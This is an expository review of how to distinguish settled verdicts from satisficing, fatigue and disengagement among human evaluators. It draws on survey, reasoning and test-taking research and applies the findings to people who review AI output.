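# Telling a Settled Verdict from Fatigue, Satisficing and Disengagement

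## What an unchanged verdict can mean

Evaluators often judge the same item more than once, or hundreds of similar items in a row, and at some point their verdicts stop changing. They may have made up their minds, or they may have stopped working on the question. Suppose a lawyer has to say whether the legal analysis in an AI-drafted memo is sound, and she says yes after one minute, after five and after thirty. The organiser of the evaluation would see the same three answers whether she had checked the citations and found no exception that would defeat the argument, or had formed an impression in the first minute and waited out the other twenty-nine.

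*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two ways for experts to grade AI-written legal work. The organisers asked evaluators to stop at 20 minutes per evaluation, even if a very precise answer seemed to need longer. Evaluators could skim or search documents of more than 100 pages. If two answers seemed equally good, they had to pick one "even if it feels like a coin toss". These rules are sensible for keeping a study moving, but they make a firm preference and a near-guess look the same in the data.

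The difference matters wherever people treat the more careful verdict as the better standard, and they rely heavily on that idea when they check AI output. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) raises the concern that human feedback trains a model on what the supervisor approves at a glance, when the aim was what she would want after fuller reflection. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) designed experiments around the same gap. They looked for tasks at which specialists succeed and unaided non-specialists fail, so that the specialists' answers could serve as the standard.

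More time seems to help on average. In the experiment behind *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with sufficient time generally scored higher on evaluation, which covered relevance, trustworthiness and stance. But an average gain doesn't show that any particular person used the extra minutes. If the lawyer did not use hers, the organiser has a hasty verdict labelled as a careful one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a potential loop that hasty approval could create for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human involvement. A tired overseer approves fluent plans quickly, developers count the approvals as successes, and further training favours plans that are easy to approve. This loop remains a conjecture.

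### Four explanations

A settled verdict is one that stays the same while the evaluator is still considering the item and would respond to relevant new evidence. Identical answers alone can't show whether the evaluator would respond to such evidence. Satisficing means stopping at the first answer that seems acceptable instead of working out the best one. Fatigue is a reduced ability to do the task after prolonged work, even when the evaluator still tries. Disengagement is the withdrawal of effort by an evaluator who could still do the task.

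All four explanations could apply to the lawyer. She may be right to have stopped changing her mind. She may have decided the memo was good enough because it was tidy and cited the correct statute. She may be on her fortieth memo of the day and keep rereading the same paragraph without taking it in. Or she may be able to find the flaw but not be trying, because she has concluded that nobody will look at her answer.

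These states can overlap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that work across organisations, distinguishes three ways review decays. In automation bias, reviewers over-trust the machine and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Decision fatigue sets in when repeated approval requests make review reflexive, and it may progress to disengagement. Automation bias can closely resemble satisficing, with the machine supplying the first acceptable answer.

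The theory of satisficing in surveys goes back to *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), which took the term from Herbert Simon's work on decision-making and applied it to people answering questionnaires. Jon Krosnick gave the theory its standard form in 1991. On his account, a careful respondent understands the question, retrieves what she knows, forms a judgement from it and reports that judgement in the terms on offer. Doing all of these steps thoroughly is optimising. In weak satisficing, she goes through every step carelessly, and so takes the first acceptable option or agrees with whatever statement the questionnaire contains. In strong satisficing, she skips retrieval and judgement and gives something that only looks like an answer, such as "don't know", the status quo, the same rating for everything on a list, or a random pick.

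Strong satisficing and disengagement may produce exactly the same behaviour, but satisficing is a rule for when to stop, while disengagement is a drop in effort. A person can satisfice and still put in all the effort she thinks the question deserves.

According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. For the lawyer, the three causes might be a very long contract, a field of law she does not practise, and a grade that nobody reads. These causes call for different remedies. Giving her another half hour addresses none of them directly, though it may make a hard task more manageable.

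The early evidence only partly supported the theory. Krosnick and Alwin used answers from about a third of the 1,468 adults in a 1980 American survey, who rated how important it was for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating. More educated respondents distinguished more between the qualities (a correlation of 0.25), as expected if ability matters, but parents, who presumably care more about the topic, distinguished no more than people without children. A respondent can also sincerely believe that all 13 are extremely important. Krosnick and Alwin admitted that they had no clear-cut way to tell whether a given person was satisficing, so they used the spread and average of the ratings as a crude substitute.

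They also expected satisficing to grow towards the end of an interview, as people tire or lose interest. In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) examined whether it grows when the same questions come back month after month. They put the same questions to one group in a German online panel in six monthly waves and randomly varied the format. In the first wave, 78% of respondents said that the state, not the individual, should be responsible for housing when that option came first on the list, compared with 50% when it came last. The order of the options carries no information about housing, so the gap of 28 percentage points roughly measures how many people in the group took a shortcut. In the five later waves the gap was between 14 and 21 points. Across their six format experiments, Kraemer and colleagues found shortcuts in every wave and no consistent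 rise or fall.

In the same study, neither cognitive ability nor motivation changed the effect of repetition. This tested whether able or motivated people react differently to seeing the same questions again, so Krosnick could still be right that less able or less motivated people satisfice more in the first place. The main analysis also covers only the 552 monthly respondents who completed all six waves, so it leaves out anyone who got bored and quit. The finding that does apply to the lawyer is that satisficing need not build up over time. She may have satisficed in the first minute, in which case her verdict has been stable ever since for a reason unrelated to reflection.

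### Settled and wrong

A settled verdict can still be wrong. An evaluator who works hard can make a sincere mistake and stick to it because they lack the relevant knowledge or misread good evidence. An error alone therefore does not show that the evaluator stopped trying.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard such mistakes are to spot from outside. In the study, 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks participants could run. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence across the 43 was nearly as high as when they had succeeded. Skill made a difference, with beginners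 fixing about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is probably time spent repairing the defect, so the figures likely overstate how much longer successful participants spent looking for it. Participants who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%). Someone checking the logs for activity might have thought they were the idle ones, when they may well have been reading.

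Asking evaluators whether they have stopped working only partly solves the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some said they skipped checks knowingly, and one called it more a problem of discipline than of awareness. Others noticed they had skipped checks only after something had visibly gone wrong.

### What each explanation predicts

If answers, confidence and activity are all ambiguous, it helps to look at where the four explanations disagree. The table shows what each predicts for five observations. Time per item is the time from seeing an item to giving a verdict on it. A known-answer item is one whose correct verdict the organisers already know, placed among the ordinary items to measure accuracy. Session position is the number of items an evaluator has judged since the last break. A default verdict is the one that takes the least effort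 or leaves things as they are.

| Observation | Settled | Satisficing | Fatigued | Disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Short on a second look, longer on new or hard items | Short, ending at the first acceptable answer | Steady or longer, and more erratic | Short on easy and hard items alike |
| Accuracy on known-answer items | As high as the evaluator's skill allows | High on easy items, low where a plausible wrong answer comes first | Falls with session position, mostly on hard items | Falls towards guessing or the default verdict |
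| Decisive new evidence | Verdict changes | Verdict changes if the evidence is obvious, but not if it takes a search | Verdict changes late or only sometimes | Verdict stays, because the evaluator does not take the evidence in |
| Higher reward | No change | Longer search, and some verdicts change | Small or brief improvement | Quick improvement |
| Rest | No change | Little change | Clear improvement | Little change, unless boredom was the cause |

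These are hypotheses, and some are weaker than others. The prediction that money does little for a tired evaluator assumes a clear distinction between being unable and being unwilling. Results from laboratory tasks that raise the reward after hours of work cast some doubt on that distinction. A person can also be in two of these states at once, or move from one to another within an afternoon.

Time per item is the easiest of the five observations to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread, because a settled evaluator and a disengaged one can both be fast on the third look at the same memo. Items with known answers are more informative, and airport screeners are routinely tested with them through inserted images of threats. An evaluator's accuracy on these items still has to be compared with the same evaluator's accuracy when fresh, because otherwise a beginner who is trying hard will look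 disengaged. An attention check, a question that anyone who reads it can answer, catches only evaluators who are not reading at all.

Presenting new evidence comes closest to the definition of a settled verdict, since it tests directly whether the evaluator would respond. But striking evidence may also regain the attention of an evaluator who had disengaged. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something like this when the agent's code visibly failed its checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 defects in silent-defect tasks that came immediately after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples are tiny, but if the pattern holds, an evaluator who responds to new evidence may already have disengaged again one item later.

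Mitchell and colleagues propose using several of these observations to routinely monitor people who oversee AI agents. Employers could track whether review time drops while approval rates stay constant, plant known errors in the agent's output, and watch whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can leave the window open for an extra minute.

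A rise in automatic approvals can wrongly suggest that people have stopped checking, even when nobody is gaming the measure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users approve each step or approve everything automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. The same Anthropic data show that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder plays down the size of that increase. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links the interruptions to complex tasks and to moments when something seems unusual. Some of these users have probably swapped step-by-step approval for looser monitoring and others may have stopped watching, but the approval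 rate doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

### How much a sign is worth

Suppose an organiser has 1,000 unchanged verdicts, 200 from disengaged evaluators and 800 from settled ones. (These numbers are invented and, for simplicity, leave out tired and satisficing evaluators.) Without further information, the probability that a given verdict comes from a disengaged evaluator is 20%.

Now suppose that 90% of the disengaged verdicts show a particular sign, such as a very short time per item, but 60% of the settled verdicts show it too, because people who have already worked out the answer are also quick. The sign then appears in 180 disengaged verdicts and 480 settled ones. Disengaged evaluators gave 27% of these 660 verdicts, so the sign raises the organiser's estimate that a verdict is disengaged only slightly, from 20% to 27%.

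A sign that appears in 40% of disengaged verdicts but only 5% of settled ones is much better evidence of disengagement, even though it misses more than half of the disengaged cases. Repeatedly missing easy known-answer items might be such a sign. Among 200 disengaged and 800 settled verdicts, a sign with these rates would appear in 80 disengaged cases and 40 settled ones, so a verdict that shows it has a 67% chance (80 out of 120) of being disengaged.

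The quantity that matters is the ratio between the two rates. In the form that Bayes' rule takes for odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (rate among disengaged ÷ rate among settled)

The prior odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The common sign has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which gives odds of 0.375, a probability of 27%. The rarer sign has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 5 = 8, which gives odds of 2, a probability of 67%.

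The absence of the common sign helps rule out disengagement. Without that sign, only 20 disengaged cases remain against 320 settled ones, so the probability of disengagement drops to about 6%. The absence of the rarer sign lowers it only to about 14%. Both signs together would raise it to 75% if they occurred independently within each group, but they may well not, because a person who answers in two seconds will probably also write a short reason. The starting share of disengaged evaluators also matters. If they gave only 5% of the unchanged verdicts, only about 30% of the people with the rarer sign would be disengaged.

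The value of an indicator depends on how often settled evaluators also show it. Organisers are least likely to have that number, because they tend to look for signs among people they already suspect. To find out how quick, terse or repetitive a settled evaluator normally is, someone has to observe evaluators who are known to be still working on the question.

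## Reasoning experiments that ask for a second answer

Psychologists who study reasoning use a procedure that comes close to the lawyer's situation. They ask a person for a quick answer to a problem, then show her the same problem again and let her reconsider for as long as she likes. Because the same person gives both answers, the researcher can see whether the extra time changed anything. Valerie Thompson and her colleagues introduced this two-response method, and later studies build on the version she published with Prowse Turner and Pennycook in 2011.

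One kind of problem in *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) depends on base rates, meaning how common each possibility is to begin with. In one example, 1,000 people attend an event, of whom 995 are I.T. technicians and 5 are professional boxers. Someone describes one attendee as strong. Is that person more likely to be a boxer or a technician? Technicians outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so although "strong" suggests a boxer, "boxer" is the better answer only if the description fits boxers more than 199 times as often as it fits technicians. If all five boxers are strong and only one technician in ten is, the event has about 100 strong technicians and 5 strong boxers.

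In the experiment, a participant gives the first answer that comes to mind and rates how right it feels. Researchers call this rating the feeling of rightness. The problem then reappears, and she takes as long as she wants before giving a final answer, which may be the same one. According to *Instinct vs Reason*, a talk that set out the idea, an intuition consists of an answer and a judgement about how right it feels. This judgement is supposed to determine whether the participant thinks any further.

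The evidence fits that idea fairly well. Wang and Thompson's *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* summarises results from base-rate problems, logic problems and other tasks. The more right a first answer felt, the less time people spent rethinking it and the less likely they were to change it. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* replicated both links and also found that answers felt more right when they came to mind quickly. The time needed to enter a response didn't affect this feeling, so a clumsy rating form probably wouldn't make evaluators less confident.

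This makes confidence an unreliable sign of careful work, because a strong feeling of rightness also makes people stop early. If the lawyer feels sure after one minute, she will probably make little use of the other twenty-nine, whether or not she is satisficing.

### How often the second answer differs

*The Relationship between Consistency and Consensuality in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Bajšanski and Žauhar, 2019) reports that people in two-response studies typically repeat their first answer in more than 70% of cases, and in some studies in about 90%. In the paper's own experiment, 70 psychology students in Croatia judged 24 syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion either follows from two premises or doesn't. The students kept 75.1% of their first answers.

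When given unlimited time to rethink, the students corrected 191 wrong answers but abandoned 227 right ones, so their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Bajšanski and Žauhar had mixed problems that most people get right, problems that split people about evenly, and problems that most people get wrong. The students moved towards the popular answer whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 76% on the problems that most people get right and fell from 32% to 20% on the problems that most people get wrong.

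Bajšanski and Žauhar explain this with a model by the psychologist Asher Koriat. In the model, a person facing a two-way choice draws a handful of considerations from a larger pool and picks the side that most of them support. When she is asked again, she draws another handful from the same pool. If most of the pool supports one side, she will probably give the same answer again and feel confident both times. People share much of the pool, so the answers that individuals repeat are also the ones most people give.

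An unchanged verdict may therefore mean only that most of a person's considerations favour the same answer. On problems that most people get wrong, the students kept 91.6% of their wrong first answers and changed 54.8% of their right ones, so an organiser who treated stability as a sign of quality would have preferred the wrong answers.

### Answers that were right from the start

The traditional view of such problems, associated with Daniel Kahneman among others, is that a quick, automatic process proposes an answer and slower deliberation may then correct it. On this view, someone who ends up saying "technician" will usually have thought "boxer" first. If so, a verdict that never changes on a tricky problem would suggest that the person didn't deliberate.

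Thompson and her colleagues had asked for the first answer that came to mind, but some participants might have deliberated anyway, and people may not know which thought came to them first. Bago and De Neys ran four experiments to address this problem. In one, they only told people to be quick. In the others, they enforced a strict deadline for the first answer, gave participants a memory task to do at the same time, or did both. If correct first answers depended on hidden deliberation, they should have become rarer as deliberating became harder.

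The results hardly varied across the four experiments. Participants often gave the correct answer first, quickly and with high confidence. In Bajšanski and Žauhar's experiment, 632 of the 823 correct final answers (77%) had already been correct the first time. That experiment had no deadline and no memory task, so some of those first answers may have involved deliberation. Even a strict deadline may leave room for a little deliberation.

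Still, these findings weaken the case against fast, stable verdicts. An experienced reviewer who reaches the right answer in seconds and then keeps it may have had no error to correct.

### A target that falls with time

Some people stop even though they are not at all sure. The older discrepancy reduction model can't easily explain this. In that model, a person sets a target, say 80% confidence, and works until she reaches it. Her confidence should then end up near 80% on every item, however long it took. In most problem-solving studies, though, people are much less confident about the answers that took them longest. Taken literally, the model also implies that someone who can't reach her target will think forever.

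In *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman proposed that the target falls as time passes. People also have a limit on how long they will spend on one item. The rule can be written as:

stop at the first time *t* when confidence(*t*) ≥ target(*t*), or when *t* reaches the limit

In an invented example, the target starts at 90% and drops by one percentage point per second. If a person thinks of an answer after 5 seconds and is 90% confident in it, she stops, because the target has fallen to 85%. On a harder item, her confidence starts at 30% and rises by half a point per second, so it meets the falling target at 50% after 40 seconds. On a third item, she makes no progress until she suddenly sees the solution at 40 seconds, and her confidence jumps to 95%. The logged time is 40 seconds for both slow items, even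 though she was sure of one answer and had lowered her standard enough to accept the other with only 50% confidence.

*A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013) tested the idea with word puzzles. In each puzzle, 44 students had to find a word that goes with each of three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". They rated their confidence after 3 seconds, then every 15 seconds, and again when they answered.

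Students' confidence rose while they worked on a puzzle, so they apparently felt they were making progress. Yet they ended up least confident about the puzzles that took them longest. Ackerman sorted each student's puzzles into four groups by how long they took. In one of the two experimental conditions, the average early rating in the second-fastest group was 33%, and the students kept working. In the slowest group, they handed in answers with the same average confidence, so they eventually accepted a level of confidence that had not been enough for them to stop early on.

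The students might have submitted weak answers only because they had to write something. To check this, Ackerman gave half of them a "don't know" button. Of these 22 students, 19 used it, after 57 seconds on average, much later than they submitted answers. But the students with the button still submitted slow answers with low confidence, and their confidence fell with time much as it did in the group without the button.

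This doesn't fully establish that standards fall. The early and late ratings of 33% come from different puzzles, and a student may keep going on one because she expects progress but stop on another because she sees no way forward. That would be a sensible use of time even if her standard stayed constant. People may also feel less sure simply because an answer took a long time. Ackerman accepts this explanation for simple tasks such as memorising pairs of familiar words. But in her 2014 problem-solving experiments, people compromised more steeply as time passed when incentives were low or when they were under time pressure. That is hard to explain if they based their confidence only on how long they had taken.

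In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov have since applied the model to real web searches as well as laboratory problems.

### Sure enough or stuck

In the 2014 model, people give up only when they run out of time. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026), the most recent extension, adds a third way to stop, in which people's confidence is so low that going on seems pointless. The article covers three experiments with 596 people in total. In two, participants completed analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to …" by choosing from four options. The third reanalysed an earlier study in which people answered general knowledge questions with a range of numbers.

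Most participants chose an answer, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer or withdraw it, usually by clicking "I don't know". So even the items on which someone gave up have an answer to mark and a confidence rating. In the standard version, a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a withdrawn one scored 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, submitting it earns 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 points on average, so submitting beats withdrawing when *p* is above 50%.

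The table shows average results for three of the groups.

| Group | Decision | Time per item | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 students, Hebrew analogies | Submitted | 30.1 s | 73% | 74% |
| | Withdrawn | 32.1 s | 30% | 30% |
| 50 online participants, English analogies | Submitted | 11.9 s | 81% | 74% |
| | Withdrawn | 17.3 s | 39% | 34% |
| 55 online participants, knowledge questions | Submitted | 20.1 s | 72% | 65% |
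| | Withdrawn | 16.8 s | 30% | 27% |

Time per item was a poor guide to why people stopped. The students took about as long to give up as to answer, the second group took longer to give up, and the third took less time. In all three groups, confidence was more than 40 points lower for withdrawn answers than for submitted ones. Part of that gap arises because people rated their confidence just before deciding, so the rating and the decision partly reflect the same judgement. Accuracy is better evidence that the two kinds of stopping differ, since participants were right more than twice as often on the items they submitted as on those they withdrew.

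People gave up with about the same confidence whether they did so early or late. For submitted analogies, confidence fell with time, as the 2014 model predicts, with average correlations between −0.29 and −0.46. Confidence did not fall with time among people who could withdraw their answers to the knowledge questions. Ackerman concludes that in some tasks the confidence people aim for stays constant. An organiser would therefore need to check how confidence changes with time in the task at hand before interpreting a slow verdict.

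Participants also sometimes worked faster without doing worse. In one condition, Ackerman offered a bonus of up to 20 pence for giving more than four correct answers per minute. These participants spent 11.0 seconds per item, compared with 13.9 seconds in the standard condition, and neither confidence nor accuracy differed reliably. They were probably just wasting less time, though a manager who saw only the shorter times might have suspected a loss of effort.

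When people can't withdraw, the answers they have given up on are mixed in with the rest. In the knowledge experiment, people who had to submit every answer were 50% confident on average and got 46% right. People who could say "I don't know" got a much higher share of their submitted answers right, although the two groups performed about equally well across all questions. The legal evaluators in *JudgmentBench* also had to choose, even when the choice felt like a coin toss. A confidence rating for each choice would have helped separate these guesses from firm preferences.

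A "don't know" button also helps, but people are reluctant to use it. In another condition, 63 participants started with the full bonus of 60 pence and lost 4 pence for each wrong answer. They could have kept the whole bonus by withdrawing every answer as fast as possible, but only one did. The others may have wanted to do well at the task or to protect their reputation on the platform. A submitted verdict therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator was sure.

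### Confident and wrong

Low confidence can be a sign that someone has given up, but people can also be confident in a wrong answer. Ackerman gave another 40 students twelve problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. Most people first think it is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

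Students were more confident on these problems than on the word puzzles, but they got fewer than half of them right. Only 6 of the 20 who had a "don't know" button used it. Ackerman gives a similar comparison from the 2014 experiments. Participants opted out of about 25% of the word puzzles and got 55% of their submitted answers right. They opted out of only 7% of the misleading problems, although their success rate on those was lower, at about 35%.

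The same holds for syllogisms. Students in Bajšanski and Žauhar's study were faster and more confident when they gave the popular answer, even when that answer was wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people were nearly as confident when they missed a defect in AI-written code as when they fixed it.

Someone's confidence can therefore show why she stopped, but organisers still need items with known answers or an independent check to find out whether she was right to stop.

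### Repeating an answer without rethinking it

People may also repeat an answer because changing it feels like admitting a mistake. The two-response method could encourage this, since the same person gives both answers within a minute or so. Some versions even show participants their first answer. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, the second screen displayed it and asked people to revise or confirm it.

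Bajšanski and Žauhar's results are compatible with such an effect. On the problems that split people about evenly, the students changed about 30% of their answers. If each answer had been an independent coin toss, they would have changed about half. Each student may have leaned consistently towards one side, or giving the first answer may have made them more likely to repeat it. Comparing these students with people who answer only once, without time pressure, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the first answer influences the second, the two groups' unhurried answers should differ.

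In the experiment that displayed the initial answer, participants had 5 seconds for each first answer, but they met that limit only 23.6% of the time, and the median response took 9 seconds. They then had to reflect for at least 10 seconds, and the median final answer took 14 seconds. The supposedly hasty and careful answers were therefore much closer in effort than intended. When an organiser finds no difference between such answers, that may be because people thought for about as long both times.

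Comparing only the first and final answers can also miss changes of mind in between. A person may say yes, come to favour no after a minute, and return to yes. *Measuring vacillations in reasoning* (2024) introduces a method in which participants press the left or right arrow key as they think to show which of two options they currently favour, so the researchers can count the switches. Someone who switched twice was evidently working on the question, even though her first and final answers match.

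The logic problems, puzzles and knowledge questions described here all have correct answers, but many of the questions on which organisers collect verdicts, such as which of two poems people prefer, do not. Koriat and his colleagues found that people also tend to repeat the majority's choice when they report personal preferences, attitudes and social beliefs. Confidence and stability may well go together on such questions too, but organisers have no correct answers against which to check whether both are misplaced.

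The evidence on confidence also comes mostly from people who were trying. In the analogy experiments, Ackerman excluded 21 of 405 participants for showing at least two of six warning signs, which included failing very easy items, spending long spells in another browser window and giving every item the same confidence rating. That is reasonable for a study of how people decide to stop thinking. But a disengaged evaluator may rate her confidence at 75% every time, and her ratings would then not show when she was sure and when she had given up.

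## Students who stop trying on low-stakes tests

People who have stopped trying may not give useful confidence ratings, so researchers who study school tests instead look at how long a student spends on each question, which a computer can record without asking her anything. Most of this research concerns low-stakes tests, whose results have no consequences for the student but may matter a great deal to her school or government. One example is PISA, which compares 15-year-olds across countries.

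On a multiple-choice test, an unmotivated student can click any option and move on. If she does so too quickly to have read and considered the question, researchers call this a rapid guess. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) notes that reported rates in large assessments range from under 1% to nearly 20%, depending on the subject, the setting and the method of detection.

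Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, call it naïve to assume that everyone does their best on a test that has little or no effect on them. Someone with a doctorate in engineering can solve complex mathematical problems, but may not feel like doing so without a reason. Wise and DeMars (2005), in *Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment*, reviewed earlier research and found that students with low motivation score substantially lower. Part of that gap may reflect ability, because weaker students also have less reason to try. Each right answer takes them more effort, and they expect to get fewer right.

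Wise and Smith proposed a demands-capacity model in which a student compares the effort an item seems to demand with the effort she has to spare at that moment, and guesses if the demand looks too high. Her spare effort depends on the stakes and on how tiring and how interesting the earlier items were. Fatigue and boredom can therefore both lead to a rapid guess, and the guess alone doesn't show which was responsible. Because the balance changes from item to item, she may guess on one question and work hard on the next.

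If a student decides whether to try before reading a question, its appearance should matter more than its difficulty. Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019), in *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, cite earlier work in which students guessed less on items with short texts or pictures, while difficulty made no significant difference. But Welling, Zink and Gnambs report that harder items tend to attract more rapid guesses, so some students probably read enough to see that a question is too hard for them.

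### Response-time effort

In 2005, Wise and Kong introduced a measure called response-time effort, the share of items on which a student's response time reaches the threshold for that item:

engagement on an item = 1 if response time ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

response-time effort = sum of engagement over all items ÷ number of items

Suppose a student answers 6 items on a 40-item test faster than the items' time thresholds. Her response-time effort is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85. If all 6 rapid responses fall in the second half, her response-time effort is 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 for the first half and 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 for the second. A classmate who gives three rapid responses in each half scores 0.85 in both halves and overall. The first student seems to have worked steadily and then tired or lost interest, while the classmate may have been choosing which items were worth the effort.

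Researchers often count a student as engaged only if her response-time effort is above 0.90. Both students would miss that cutoff, although the first student's answers in the first half of the test may be good.

Students with the same score can also lose very different numbers of points by guessing. The first student has a 25% chance of getting each of the 6 items right by guessing. If she would have had a 75% chance with full effort, she loses 3 points on average. If she would have had only a 30% chance, she loses 0.3 points. To estimate the loss, an organiser therefore needs to know how well the student could have done, as well as how often she guessed.

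Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, note that the measure is meant for items on which students must select an answer before moving on. If students can skip items, someone who leaves one after two seconds may plan to come back to it later.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is the same for every item, such as 3 seconds, but it doesn't account for how much there is to read. A common alternative sets each item's threshold at 10% of the average time students take on it, with a maximum of 10 seconds. An item that takes 80 seconds on average gets a threshold of 8 seconds, while one that takes 150 seconds gets 10 instead of 15 because of the cap.

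Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, chose this rule because it rarely flags students who were working, though it misses some disengaged students. Other researchers use 15%, 20% or 30% of the average time. At 30%, the threshold for the 80-second item would be 24 seconds, which catches more disengaged students but also wrongly flags more students who work fast.

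Widespread guessing weakens any rule based on the average response time, because the guesses pull the average down. If everyone works for 80 seconds, the 10% threshold is 8 seconds. If half of them guess after 3 seconds instead, the average falls to 41.5 seconds and the threshold to about 4. A guess after 5 seconds would then pass as a serious answer.

Researchers can also look for two peaks in the distribution of response times, one for guesses and one for serious answers, and set the threshold at the low point between them. Deribo and colleagues point out that this works only if the two groups take clearly different amounts of time. Guesses that take 1 to 3 seconds are easy to tell from serious answers that take at least a minute, but time alone can't separate the two if serious answers can be as quick as guesses.

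All of these methods except the fixed threshold need data from earlier test-takers. In *The Effects of Personalized Nudges on Cognitively Disengaged Student Behavior*, Arslan and Finn (2023) instead estimated the shortest time in which an excellent student could solve each item on a new mathematics test. They added up the time needed to read the text very fast, carry out the necessary mental steps and make the mouse clicks. The resulting thresholds ranged from 4 to 54 seconds. An organiser could do the same for a legal memo before anyone had graded it, though the mental steps would be much harder to list.

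### Why fast answers count as guesses

Researchers distinguish guesses from quick knowledge by checking how often the fast responses are right. On items with four options, random guesses should be right about 25% of the time. Lindner and colleagues used this check, among others, to choose their threshold.

If 70 of 100 responses that take less than 5 seconds on a four-option item are correct, many of these students knew the answer, and the threshold is too high. If about 25 are correct, as expected from guessing, few of the students can have known the answer. Even 10 students who knew it among 90 guessers would raise the expected number to 32 or 33. Researchers can therefore use this check to estimate roughly how many quick but serious answers they have flagged by mistake.

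However, guessers don't choose evenly between the options. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, describe a test on which rapid guessers preferred the middle options. These guessers were right 33% of the time when the correct answer was B but only 14% of the time when it was D. Comparing accuracy with the 25% expected by chance is therefore safer across many items than on a single item, if the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions.

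Accuracy at chance level shows that responses contain almost no information about what students know, but not why they guessed. A student who glances at an item, correctly decides she can't solve it and guesses will be right as often as one who never looked at it.

The check also needs enough people answering each item to measure how accurate the fastest answers are. The items must have known answers, so the check can't be used on legal verdicts that experts disagree about.

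### When pupils start to guess

Lindner and colleagues studied when pupils begin to guess during a test. They gave 36 multiple-choice science items to 401 fifth and sixth graders in northern Germany, whose average age was just under 11. The test had no time limit, and the pupils knew it had no consequences for them. After each item, they rated how much fun it had been. An answer counted as a guess if it took less than 15% of the average time on that item, a threshold that averaged 5.6 seconds. The position of the items varied, so harder items at the end of the test could not alone explain a rise in guessing.

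The researchers sorted the pupils with a latent class model, which infers which unobserved group each pupil belongs to. It placed 56.6% of pupils in a group that never guessed rapidly. Another 23.8% began guessing rapidly late in the test. Those who began early, those who began in the middle and those who guessed occasionally throughout each made up between 5% and 8%.

School type was by far the strongest predictor of early guessing, and pupils at academic-track schools were much less likely to start guessing early than other pupils. Pupils with low working memory, which the researchers measured by asking them to repeat lists of digits backwards, were more likely to start early. So were pupils with low general reasoning ability, though this link was weaker once the model included the other predictors. Pupils who scored above average on these two tests were not much less likely to start early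 than those with average scores. Boys and girls did not differ significantly.

Enjoyment mattered less than one might expect. Pupils who enjoyed the first items less guessed more overall, but this did not clearly affect when they started guessing. When Lindner and colleagues looked at enjoyment alone, pupils whose enjoyment fell more steeply started guessing earlier. In the full model, that link narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). The result is too close to the threshold to count as evidence against the link, and 11-year-olds may not be good at rating their own motivation.

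Neither fatigue nor disengagement fully explains these results. The link with working memory suggests that some pupils guessed because concentrating had become too hard for them. Lindner and colleagues also cite research in which students guessed more in the afternoon. But adding a picture to an item cut the odds of a rapid guess by about two-thirds among pupils who guessed at least once. Many of them could apparently still try when an item looked inviting, although a picture can also make a problem easier to understand.

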